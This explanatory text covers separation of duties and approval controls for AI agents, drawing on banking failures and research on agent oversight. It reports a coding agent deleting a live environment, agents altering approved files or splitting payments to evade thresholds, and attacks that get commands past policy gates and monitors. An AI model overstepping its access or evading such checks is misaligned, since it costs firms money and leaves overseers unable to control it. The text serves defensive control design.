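The CIO, whose traders thought the old model overstated their risk, requested the new one. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the man who built it worked for the CIO and had never developed a VaR model before. A separate Model Review Group had to approve the model, so the bank had formally separated building from approval. But CIO staff pressed the group to hurry. The reviewers approved the model after limited testing against past results, even though they knew that someone had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another.

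One spreadsheet contained an error that made markets look calmer than they were. It should have divided each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. This halved every measured movement, so a rise from 4 to 6 counted as 20% instead of 40%. It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from this error, since the traders had expected even a correct model to produce a lower figure. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes in remarks quoted in IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

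Other measures continued to indicate high risk. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. By April the portfolio's sensitivity to credit prices exceeded its limit by more than 1,000%. Managers mostly raised the limits, ignored the breaches or argued that the measures were wrong. One measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, which turned out to be very close to the actual loss, but a senior CIO risk officer had dismissed its results as "garbage".

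The risk staff at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) were in a weak position to object. The task force found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's chief risk officer had started early that year and was still learning the job. The *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) concluded that the office had shown poor judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter.

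JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to its regulator, includes several remedies involving the board's risk committee. The committee was to receive more systematic reports on model approvals, how the bank set significant limits and how it responded to breaches. The bank would also need the committee's agreement to hire or fire the chief risk officer. This last change matters most for separating duties, because risk managers aren't independent if their jobs depend on the people they limit.

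An organization with AI agents can repeat the CIO's mistake even without a spreadsheet error. Suppose the invoice agent must stop if it makes more than 20 wrong payments per 1,000, and its owner proposes to count only errors still uncorrected after a week. If staff correct half of the errors within a week, the reported rate halves, and an agent that makes 40 errors per 1,000 stays just within the limit. Whoever changes a measure should run the old and new versions on the same payments. If the new version reports half the old rate, the limit should be halved too, until someone independent of the owner has shown that the old measure was wrong.

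### The four steps of a release

A release is a new version of the agent put into use. It should pass through four people. The builder makes the version and lists everything that changed since the last one. An independent tester tries it on cases the builder hasn't seen, including attempts to make it exceed each limit and take each forbidden action. The approver compares the test results with the mandate and decides whether the version may go live. An installer then puts exactly the approved version into the live system.

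The tester, rather than the builder, has to choose the test cases, because builders who write their own tests will usually test for the problems they already thought of. The test also needs enough cases. If an agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong and the errors occur independently, a test on 200 invoices will find no errors about 13% of the time. With 500 invoices, the chance falls below 1%.

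As in *L3M*, the installer should receive the version identified by its digest, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed after approval. Another person then compares the approver's digest with the one on every machine where the agent runs, a tedious step that firms tend to skip.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described its failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings. Knight was preparing its automated order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and to reuse the setting that had once switched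 Power Peg on.

Knight's Power Peg function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when the whole order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that the function used to determine when to stop. This broke the function, which was no longer in use, and nobody tested it afterwards.

On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for their own code. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete.

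The router had 212 customer orders to fill on that server. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. Knight lost more than $460 million.

From about 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of Knight's staff. The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not normally read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

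The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit also failed because it was not connected to anything that could stop the router. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, so they had to remember them. The technology staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they believed was at fault, from the seven servers where it worked. This started Power Peg on those servers as well.

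A second technician would probably have prevented this, but only by checking each server. Someone who just approved the first technician's notes would have repeated the omission. Removing the new code was also a change to a live system, made in a hurry and without checking what it would expose. A firm should test rolling back to the previous version before a release, while it has time.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight's router was ordinary software that followed fixed rules. An AI agent running in several copies can fail the same way if one copy keeps old instructions, and the fault may be harder to see because the outdated copy will keep producing plausible work.

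### Which changes need fresh approval

Knight changed its code deliberately, but an agent can change without anyone editing its code. It also depends on written instructions, called prompts, on its tools, reference documents, stored memory and permissions, and on a language model that usually belongs to another company. A change to any of these can alter what the agent pays.

| What changes | Example | Approval needed |
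|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Ignore small price differences" | Full release, even for one sentence |
| Tool | The payment tool starts to accept foreign accounts | Full release |
| Reference document | A new threshold in the purchasing policy | Someone other than the document's author |
| Memory | The agent stores "this supplier always rounds up" | Approval of what it may store, then regular review |
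| Permission or limit | The daily limit rises | Owner and risk function |
| Vendor's model | A new version replaces the old one | Full set of tests, then the approver |

A one-sentence change to a prompt needs a full release because its effect has little to do with its length. Adding "Ignore small price differences", for example, could let through thousands of overcharged invoices. Firms will find this slow and may want to exempt changes that the builder calls minor, but that would let the builder decide which of their own changes need review.

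Reference documents are easy to overlook because people often don't think of them as part of the software. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a procurement agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold the company had replaced long before, because the old policy was still in the collection the agent searched. In their system, an agent's documents, including its prompts and tool guides, remain drafts until someone publishes them, and the agent can use only published versions. Nobody, however senior, may publish a version they wrote, and the system itself enforces this rule instead of relying on the user interface.

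That rule applies only if the organization switches it on. By default, the system approves every new document immediately, which suits one person working alone. One line in a configuration file turns on the stricter mode, so whoever controls that file decides whether duties are separated. That person should neither write nor approve the documents. Even in the stricter mode, a careless reviewer can approve an incorrect document.

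Sulpovar and colleagues tested their system with 30 questions designed to tempt an agent into using outdated documents. Answers passed 97% of the time with their system and 90 to 93% with ordinary keyword search. The gain is modest, on a test built to show this weakness, and they did not test whether separate approval improves the documents. Their second experiment matters more for release testing. In a collection of 1,060 documents, a common method of searching by meaning returned different documents for the same question in 80% of cases. An agent using this method may pass a test and later read different documents even though nobody has changed anything, so the tester should run each case several times.

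Memory is harder to control because it changes as the agent works, and no one can approve every entry. The release should instead specify what kinds of things the agent may remember. It can let the agent note that a supplier sends invoices on Fridays, but not that the supplier's invoices needn't match its orders, because the agent would then be adopting a new payment rule for itself. Testers should also test a new version with the memory it will have in use, since it may behave differently with six months of notes than with none.

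The vendor's model is the part of the agent that the firm controls least. Many vendors offer both a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the latest one. If the firm uses that name, the vendor's engineers can change the agent overnight without the firm's tester or approver knowing. A firm should use the fixed version and treat each move to a newer one as a release. When the vendor announces that it will withdraw the old version, the firm has to test the new one before then. If the vendor offers no fixed version, the firm can run the same test invoices every morning and hold payments if the results change. These tests detect a change only after it has happened, so the agent's limits should be lower than they would be with a fixed version.

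A better model can be less safe in a given job. It may make fewer mistakes reading invoices but be more likely to settle a mismatch that the old model would have referred to a person. The firm needs its own test cases to detect this, because a vendor's general test scores won't show it.

### Agents that write and install code

A coding agent does the builder's work. If it can also install the code it writes, it controls two steps of the release, and if it can also mark its own changes as reviewed, it controls nearly all of them. Someone other than the engineer who directs the agent should review the code. That engineer asked for the change and probably wants it finished, so the engineer and the agent count as one party.

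Amazon had a problem with excess access of this kind in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. According to the newspaper, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption in one region to a service that customers use to track their spending.

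Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting. Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

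Amazon's account is, if anything, the more useful one for designing controls, even though Amazon has an obvious interest in blaming an access setting rather than a product it sells. An agent that works with an engineer's credential gets every permission the engineer has, including those the engineer has never used and would hesitate to use. A coding agent should have its own credential, which lets it propose changes to a separate copy of the system but not install them on the live one. The peer review that Amazon added is the control Knight lacked, and it would have been worth having whether a person or an agent deleted the environment.

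### Permission, capability and the second signature

As models improve, organizations will want to give agents more freedom. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an agent's capability should not determine what it is allowed to do. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval for it. Their framework grades an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and, separately, its permission from A1 to A5.

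| Permission | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Perform one task when called | Start each task and correct errors |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a series of steps | Supervise, and approve or reverse actions |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, handle exceptions |
| A5 | Run operations under a policy | Set the policy |

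Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could have. They then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent needs a redesign before it goes into use. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

The paper describes two systems in use, each restricted to one level below what it could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4 but is limited to A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at A3 but only gives advice, because a wrongly sized piece of equipment is very hard to replace once it is down a well. These cases show that a large company can run agents this way, but they include no error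 rates or comparisons, so they can't show that the restrictions prevented any harm.

Each component agent in the data system has a capability of C3, but together they reach C4 because a supervising agent combines their work into a plan. Zheng and colleagues therefore assess the system as a whole. A company that graded each agent separately would underestimate what the agents can do together and set the ceiling too low.

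Separating permission from capability also helps with vendor updates. When the vendor releases a stronger model, the agent's capability may rise, but its permission stays the same until someone decides to change it. A more reliable agent may need less supervision, and the firm can then raise its permission. Safin and Balta explain that it should do so carefully because there are fewer chances to correct errors when fewer people are involved, so an agent that works alone should usually have less power to make costly changes. An agent that only reads new laws and writes summaries can run unsupervised much sooner than one that sends payments.

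The framework leaves the final decision to an organization's existing risk process, and the grades alone would not stop an enthusiastic owner from raising a permission. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), by an architect at IBM, builds the separation of duties into the process for changing an agent's powers. A policy engineer drafts any policy that widens those powers, and two other people must sign it before it takes effect. One signatory belongs to the business that runs the agents, and the other is an auditor in the second line of defence, who may not draft policies. Either signatory can narrow the agent's powers alone and tell the others afterwards. The policy engineer later writes up that change for both to sign in the ordinary way.

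The asymmetry makes sense. A policy change alters what every agent it covers may do, at once and without a new installation, so a mistake that widens the policy can spread before anyone notices. A mistake that narrows it usually causes some delay. Refusing an action by default may create no new security risk, as Goujon argues, but an agent that suddenly can't pay suppliers may leave a hospital without supplies, so whoever narrows a limit should also have to arrange for people to do the work.

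Some changes are hard to classify as narrowing or widening the agent's freedom. Lowering the price difference at which the agent must refer an invoice narrows it. Removing a referral condition because it caused too many false alarms widens it, even if the builder calls the change cleanup. Replacing one tool with another may do both. The safest rule is to require two signatures whenever anyone disagrees about how to classify a change.

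Goujon's book is conceptual and reports no measured results. In its cost model, which uses assumed figures, the people who govern the agents account for 60% of the yearly running cost, so the full set of roles suits only large organizations. The three-person firm can still keep the central rule. The director and the bookkeeper must both sign to raise a limit, but either can lower it. Restoring an earlier policy after a mistake also requires both signatures if that policy allowed larger payments than the faulty one, because restoring it widens the agent's powers.

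## Approving individual actions

Even with a signed mandate and an approved version, the invoice agent will propose some incorrect payments. A firm can have a person approve every action, only those above a threshold, or a batch at once. Or it can approve only the mandate and review the agent's actions afterwards.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A few costly actions that are hard to undo | Reviewers run out of time and attention |
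| Approve above a threshold | Many small actions and a few large ones | Someone can split a large action into small ones |
| Approve a batch | Similar actions that can wait a few hours | One bad item hides among good ones |
| Approve the mandate, review later | Small or reversible actions, or ones where delay does harm | The harm comes before the review |

Large, irreversible actions, such as sending £50,000 abroad or deleting a customer database, deserve individual approval. Most firms do few of these in a day, so waiting for approval slows work very little.

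A later review is enough if it happens before a mistake becomes permanent. A draft letter can wait a week for review, but a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse within minutes of being sent. A firm can sometimes allow time for review by holding all approved payments until four o'clock, so that anyone who notices a mistake before then can cancel the payment.

The need for speed can outweigh both considerations. An agent that freezes a bank card after a suspicious purchase has to act within seconds, and staff can easily lift a mistaken freeze, so requiring approval would do more harm than good. When an action is both urgent and irreversible, such as selling shares in a falling market, approval would take too long and a later review couldn't undo the action, so the firm has to rely on tight limits in the mandate.

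Reviewing payments in batches can make duplicates easier to spot. Someone who approves payments one at a time may not notice two invoices for the same delivery, but in a list sorted by supplier they appear next to each other. The approver needs to be able to remove one payment and release the rest. Otherwise, in a batch of 50, the approver has a reason to let a doubtful payment through to avoid delaying the other 49.

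### Thresholds and reviewers' time

The invoice agent's mandate allows 100 payments a day because one supervisor has to review them all. In a busier firm, agents might propose 400 a day, which would take 20 hours to review at three minutes each. If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, the firm needs four reviewers. A single reviewer would leave 280 payments unreviewed each day, or 1,400 after five days. The reviewer could also clear all 400 by spending 54 seconds on each, and the log would show the same approvals as if the review had been careful.

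A threshold reduces the work considerably, because a few large payments usually account for most of the money. The figures below are invented but follow this pattern.

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Average | Total | Time to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over £5,000 | 20 | £21,000 | £420,000 | 1 hour |
| £500 to £5,000 | 80 | £1,500 | £120,000 | 4 hours |
| Under £500 | 300 | £200 | £60,000 | 15 hours |

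One hour of review covers 70% of the money with a threshold of £5,000, and five hours cover 90% with a threshold of £500. Reviewing the payments below £500 would take another 15 hours and cover only the last 10%, so the firm might do better to spend some of that time on longer reviews of the larger payments.

A firm can estimate the threshold above which payments should be reviewed. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, a three-minute review costs £1.50. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches 90% of those, and the firm never recovers money sent by mistake. A review then saves 0.9% of the payment on average, so it pays for itself on payments above about £167. If the firm usually recovers three-quarters of the money later, the break-even point rises to about £667. If the firm recovers nothing but a hurried reviewer catches only 15% of errors, the break-even point is £1,000.

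This calculation works for honest mistakes, which don't depend on where the threshold is. But a fraudster can split a payment to stay under the approval threshold, just as they can to stay under the mandate's limit on single payments. If the threshold is £5,000, six invoices for £4,000 each never reach a reviewer. An agent could also split payments without any fraud, if its instructions reward fast payment and small payments go through faster.

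The remedy is again a running total. If the firm adds up each supplier's unreviewed payments over the past 30 days, the second £4,000 invoice goes to a person. The total has to include payments by every agent in the firm. It should also group suppliers that share a bank account, because the fraudster may have registered six company names.

Six payments below the threshold, each to a different company with its own account, would still go through without review. If the payment system randomly picks 10% of payments below the threshold for review, the chance of picking at least one of the six is 47%. This adds 38 reviews a day, which take just under two hours in total. Nobody who can change the agent should be able to predict which payments the system will pick.

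Actions that don't involve money need thresholds in other units. An agent that needs approval to delete more than 1,000 customer records could delete 10,000 without approval in batches of 500, so the limit should count records deleted per day rather than per command.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Approval is useful only if the approver notices what is wrong. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*). The bank's sanctions screening had stopped four transactions, totaling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared them, but the transactions remained stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on this screen already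 contained 15 zeros, and the employee did not delete them.

A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit was posted. Reversing the credit took several more hours.

No money left the bank. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes Citigroup as saying that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the funds. That is easy to believe, since the amount was about 540 times the bank's market value. But the bank might have been able to execute a smaller mistaken payment. According to an internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, and 13 the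 year before.

Citigroup followed the maker-checker rule when an employee mistakenly added $81 trillion to one account, but the first two employees missed the error. A third found it by looking at the bank's balances, where an error that large is obvious regardless of what the entry screen looks like. A simple software limit on the amount would also have caught it, at almost no cost.

### Three people and the Revlon payment

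In August 2020, Citigroup had a more expensive failure involving three people. Its subsidiary Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them about $900 million of its own money.

The trial court's 2021 opinion explains how the payment passed a procedure that required one person to enter it, a second to check it and a third to approve it. The simplest way to pay this interest in the bank's loan software was to enter a full repayment of the loan and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required changing three settings. The person who entered the payment changed only one, and the checker and the approver both wrongly believed that was enough.

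All three were therefore checking against the same mistaken idea of how the software worked. A fourth colleague with the same training might well have agreed with them. Someone who looked only at the amount about to leave the bank would have been much more likely to stop the payment.

Recovering the Revlon money took more than two years because it had reached other people. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to give back more than $500 million, as the law firm Choate recounts in its summary of the appeals court's decision that Citibank could recover it. The dispute ended when ten lenders settled in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Citigroup reversed the much larger credit of 2024 within hours because it had moved only between the bank's own ledger accounts.

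### Why another checker may not help

People also tend to take less care when they know others are checking the same thing, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The first checker expects the second to catch anything serious, and the second assumes the first has already looked. Whoever prepares the payment may also be less careful.

Adding a second checker can let more errors through if both checkers become less careful. Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of errors. Two equally careful checkers whose mistakes are independent together miss 1%. But if each relaxes and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, more than the one careful checker. In this example, the second checker helps only if each misses less than about 32% of errors.

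As with the faulty supplier list, extra checkers don't remove errors that have a shared cause. If a confusing screen misleads everyone who sees it in 5% of cases, even ten checkers will all be wrong in those cases. A check is independent to the extent that what misleads the maker doesn't also mislead the checker.

A firm can improve this check by giving the checker different information. For a large payment, a second clerk could read the original instruction and type the amount into a form without seeing the first entry. The software would then compare the two amounts. At Citigroup, the second clerk would have typed 280. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it makes sense only for the most important payments.

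The firm can also make each checker responsible for a different fact. One checker confirms that the amount matches the invoice, and another phones the supplier to confirm the bank account. Neither can then skip a check on the assumption that the other has done it. The drawback is that only one person checks each fact.

Agents write fluent explanations, which can mislead the person approving their actions. If the invoice agent misreads a delivery note, its explanation to the payments supervisor will repeat the error and may make it sound convincing. The payment system should therefore collect the facts itself and show the supervisor the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the date the supplier's account was last changed. The supervisor can then read the agent's explanation.

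*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval screens that let the user edit an action before approving it, not just accept or reject it. Editing saves time, but a supervisor who changes the account number and then approves the payment has both prepared and approved it, which violates segregation of duties. A different person should approve an edited payment.

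### How often people approve agents' requests

The best current figures come from software development, where coding agents ask for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. It also announced that an automated check would replace most of the requests, so Anthropic had a reason to show that people review badly.

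An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, the organization has to show them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, itself an AI system, blocked 89% of the same commands.

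These testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own systems, since they knew they were in a study and the projects weren't theirs. A payments supervisor checking an unfamiliar bank account is also doing a different job from a developer checking a command. Even so, the result is bad enough that a firm shouldn't assume its own approvers catch most errors. If 86% of dangerous requests get past one reviewer, about 75% will still get through after adding a second who is equally inattentive but independent.

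Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. They probably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they are concerned about safety. But people can understand a plan and form an opinion about it, so approving a plan may be a better use of their attention than approving the 60 commands that carry it out. Approving a plan achieves little, though, unless the plan limits which commands the agent can run.

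Approval requests often don't tell users enough about the action they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a named script may look routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that displaying a request does not ensure that people understand it, and that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

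Many users stop reviewing requests one by one. Anthropic found that 62% had switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to approval fatigue from having to click "approve" too often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a wish to keep working rather than from growing trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval of agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience.

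Companies should be especially wary of an "always allow" button. Clicking it changes the mandate by widening what the agent may do, and the person clicking it usually just wants to finish a task. A firm should remove the button from any agent that can move money or change a live system. If the same request keeps coming up and is always harmless, the approver can propose a new rule, which needs the two signatures required for widening the agent's powers.

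Refusing a request may also fail to prevent what the approver meant to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a developer who refused several requests, saw the agent try another way, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. For the invoice agent, refusing a payment should block the invoice until a person reopens it. Otherwise, the agent may propose the same payment again from another account or split it in two.

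Most of these developers were reviewing agents that they had set to work themselves, so their approvals were not independent even when they reviewed carefully. The payments supervisor is better placed to approve independently, provided that the head of accounts payable doesn't judge the supervisor by how quickly the queue empties.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

If people can review only some of an agent's actions, the organization needs a way to select which ones. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal for this with a group of banks and technology companies, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Under SAFR, an agent must declare each action and have it authorized and assessed before carrying it out.

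Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components for checking an agent's proposed action. The first confirms that the proposal comes from a registered agent. The second stores rules from the law, the firm's policies and the mandates that users give their agents. The third compares the proposed action with those rules and determines what happens next. The fourth logs every decision; the system can add entries, but nobody can alter the log without leaving a trace. A structured record called the governance envelope passes between the components and states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

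There are four possible outcomes. For the invoice agent, they might work as follows.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny | The agent proposes a payment from an account outside its mandate |
| Escalate | The invoice matches the order, but there is no record of delivery |
| Auto-execute | A £180 invoice from a regular supplier matches everything |
| Observe | A £180 invoice matches, but the supplier is new |

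Under "observe", the action goes ahead and the system flags it for monitoring. This suits a £180 payment but not a large transfer, because the money would be gone before anyone looked.

SAFR bases the choice on five factors, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026): whether the action can be reversed, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The last factor is a useful addition to a money threshold, because a £400 payment at 3 a.m. to a country where the firm has no suppliers deserves more attention than the usual £4,000 rent payment.

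Boksic's company sells software for monitoring this kind of traffic, and the article promotes it. But the article also points out a real weakness, which the SAFR paper acknowledges. The agent writes its own account of what it checked, and an attacker who has misled the agent could make it write a false but consistent account. The part of the system that assesses the payment should therefore look up the order and delivery record itself.

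Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. The agent can produce the governance record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway is clearly better for segregation of duties if every route to the bank passes through it, because the agent then can't skip the check by failing to declare an action.

SAFR is an industry proposal. It is not regulatory guidance or a statement of supervisory expectations, and it does not indicate what future guidance will contain (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Banks are therefore not required to follow SAFR and can't treat adopting it as proof of compliance. Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others contributed examples of its use. These show that firms can apply SAFR to payments and other tasks, but they don't measure how many bad payments it stops.

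MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a new phase of this work on 19 November 2026 (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). It includes a common protocol that lets a bank find out who an agent represents and what authority it has. MAS will also set up a sandbox (a supervised trial) in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments. Companies will write the mandates for their treasury agents, and the banks will set the controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction. This puts the two duties in different organizations, a stronger separation than most firms can achieve internally. Chia also advised consumers not to give agents their login details, since a bank can't tell whether an agent using them is acting within its instructions.

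### Jing's test of separated duties

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a similar checkpoint on an agent that runs commands on a computer. The design has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. An executor checks the approval again and runs only what the gate has passed. An auditor reviews the records afterwards. The gate uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and the agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the records.

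Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 cases in which part of the system was broken. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system, from one with no controls to the full design. Five of the 122 attempts to get past the rules could not have run on the test computer, so the main results count only the other 117.

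| Variant | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| No controls | 115 (98.3%) |
| Simple gate | 51 (43.6%) |
| Full four-role design | 36 (30.8%) |
| Full design with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

In this test, a sandbox is an operating system restriction that limits which files the agent can change. It stopped 27 of the 106 attacks that the complete system stopped, or about a quarter. It also stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the four roles, so a firm that separated the duties but left out the sandbox would have had four times as many successful attacks. The simple gate stopped the most attacks, 64.

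The complete system also refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it covered a narrower set of folders than the gate's rules did. A firm could avoid some of these refusals by making the two match. At that rate, 400 legitimate actions a day would leave staff with about 44 refusals to sort out. With only 54 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%.

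The test does not measure how well a human approver works in this design, because Jing counted every action the gate sent to a person for approval as if it had gone ahead. This assumption is cautious, since a good approver would have improved the results, though one like Anthropic's testers would have improved them only slightly.

Jing also tried simply instructing three language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Under the same counting rule, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions, but this includes cases in which a model asked for approval as instructed. The figure therefore reflects what happens when nobody is there to answer more than whether the models obeyed. A more informative result is that, unlike a fixed rule, the models often gave different answers to the same case. They gave the same answer in all five attempts in only 49 to 71% of cases, depending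 on the model.

Jing designed both the system and the attacks, and ran the benchmark on one computer. The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. But these were not the five the model had predicted, so the close agreement is partly luck. An attacker who studied the system for weeks might find methods that Jing did not include. The order of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

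### Approving exact content, once

Jing's most useful findings for ordinary firms are about what an approval covers. In an early version of Jing's system, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and change it before the executor ran it. In two of seven trials, this deleted a file Jing had planted as a target. Jing then tied each approval to a digest of the file's exact contents and had the system recompute the digest just before running the file. After that, the attack failed in all seven trials. In the larger set of 31 attempts to misuse an approval, adding the check just before running raised the number blocked from 19 to 28.

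Even without an attack, the details of a payment can change after it is approved. Suppose the supervisor approves "pay invoice 1187" at ten o'clock, and someone updates the supplier's bank details at eleven. If the system looks up the account when it sends the money at noon, it pays an account that the supervisor never saw. The approval should cover the amount, currency, supplier, account number and invoice, and a change to any of them should cancel it. Approval of a batch should cover every payment in it, and any change to the list should cancel that approval too.

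An approval also has to expire after one use. Jing found that an earlier version of the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. With payments, a poor connection would be the usual cause of reuse. For example, an agent sends £4,200, receives no confirmation from the bank, and sends it again. If the approval still works, the supplier gets £8,400. The payment system should mark the approval as used before it sends the money, and check with the bank whether the first payment went through before anyone approves a second.

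The system that makes the payment should record which approvals have been used, because an agent that tracked its own approvals could reuse one by mistake. An unused approval should also expire at a set time, such as the end of the day. In Jing's design, a request that nobody answers counts as refused. This is the right default for payments, but someone then has to watch for urgent requests that lapse while the approver is away.

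Tying approval to a digest of the exact content doesn't cover code that an approved script downloads when it runs, so the firm has to block the download or have someone approve that code too. The digest also can't correct an approver's misreading. If Citigroup had tied its approval to the exact amount, the system would have confirmed that the second official had approved $81 trillion.

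## Using one AI system to check another

People can review only a fraction of what fast agents do, so organizations increasingly have a second AI system check the first. Current institutions still assume that oversight at human speed is enough, according to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People don't have to review each step of a formal proof, because a program can check it by fixed rules, but no such program can tell whether a supplier did the work listed on an invoice.

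The usual design copies maker-checker, with one agent preparing a transaction and another validating it. Microsoft's guidance, cited by Jing, illustrates this with financial services. Whether this separates duties depends on what the two agents have in common. *Agentic Separation of duties*, from the analyst newsletter ctoadvisor, proposes giving the agents different roles, different underlying models and separate governance, with different owners who can each block a decision.

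That list leaves out the evidence the checker relies on. A validator that reads only the invoice agent's summary can check whether the summary is consistent, but not whether it is true. In the large firm, a checking agent would count as a second party if the treasury analyst wrote its instructions, the automation engineer had no access to it, and it fetched the order and the delivery record itself. The checking agent should be able to stop a payment but not change one.

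### When both systems make the same mistake

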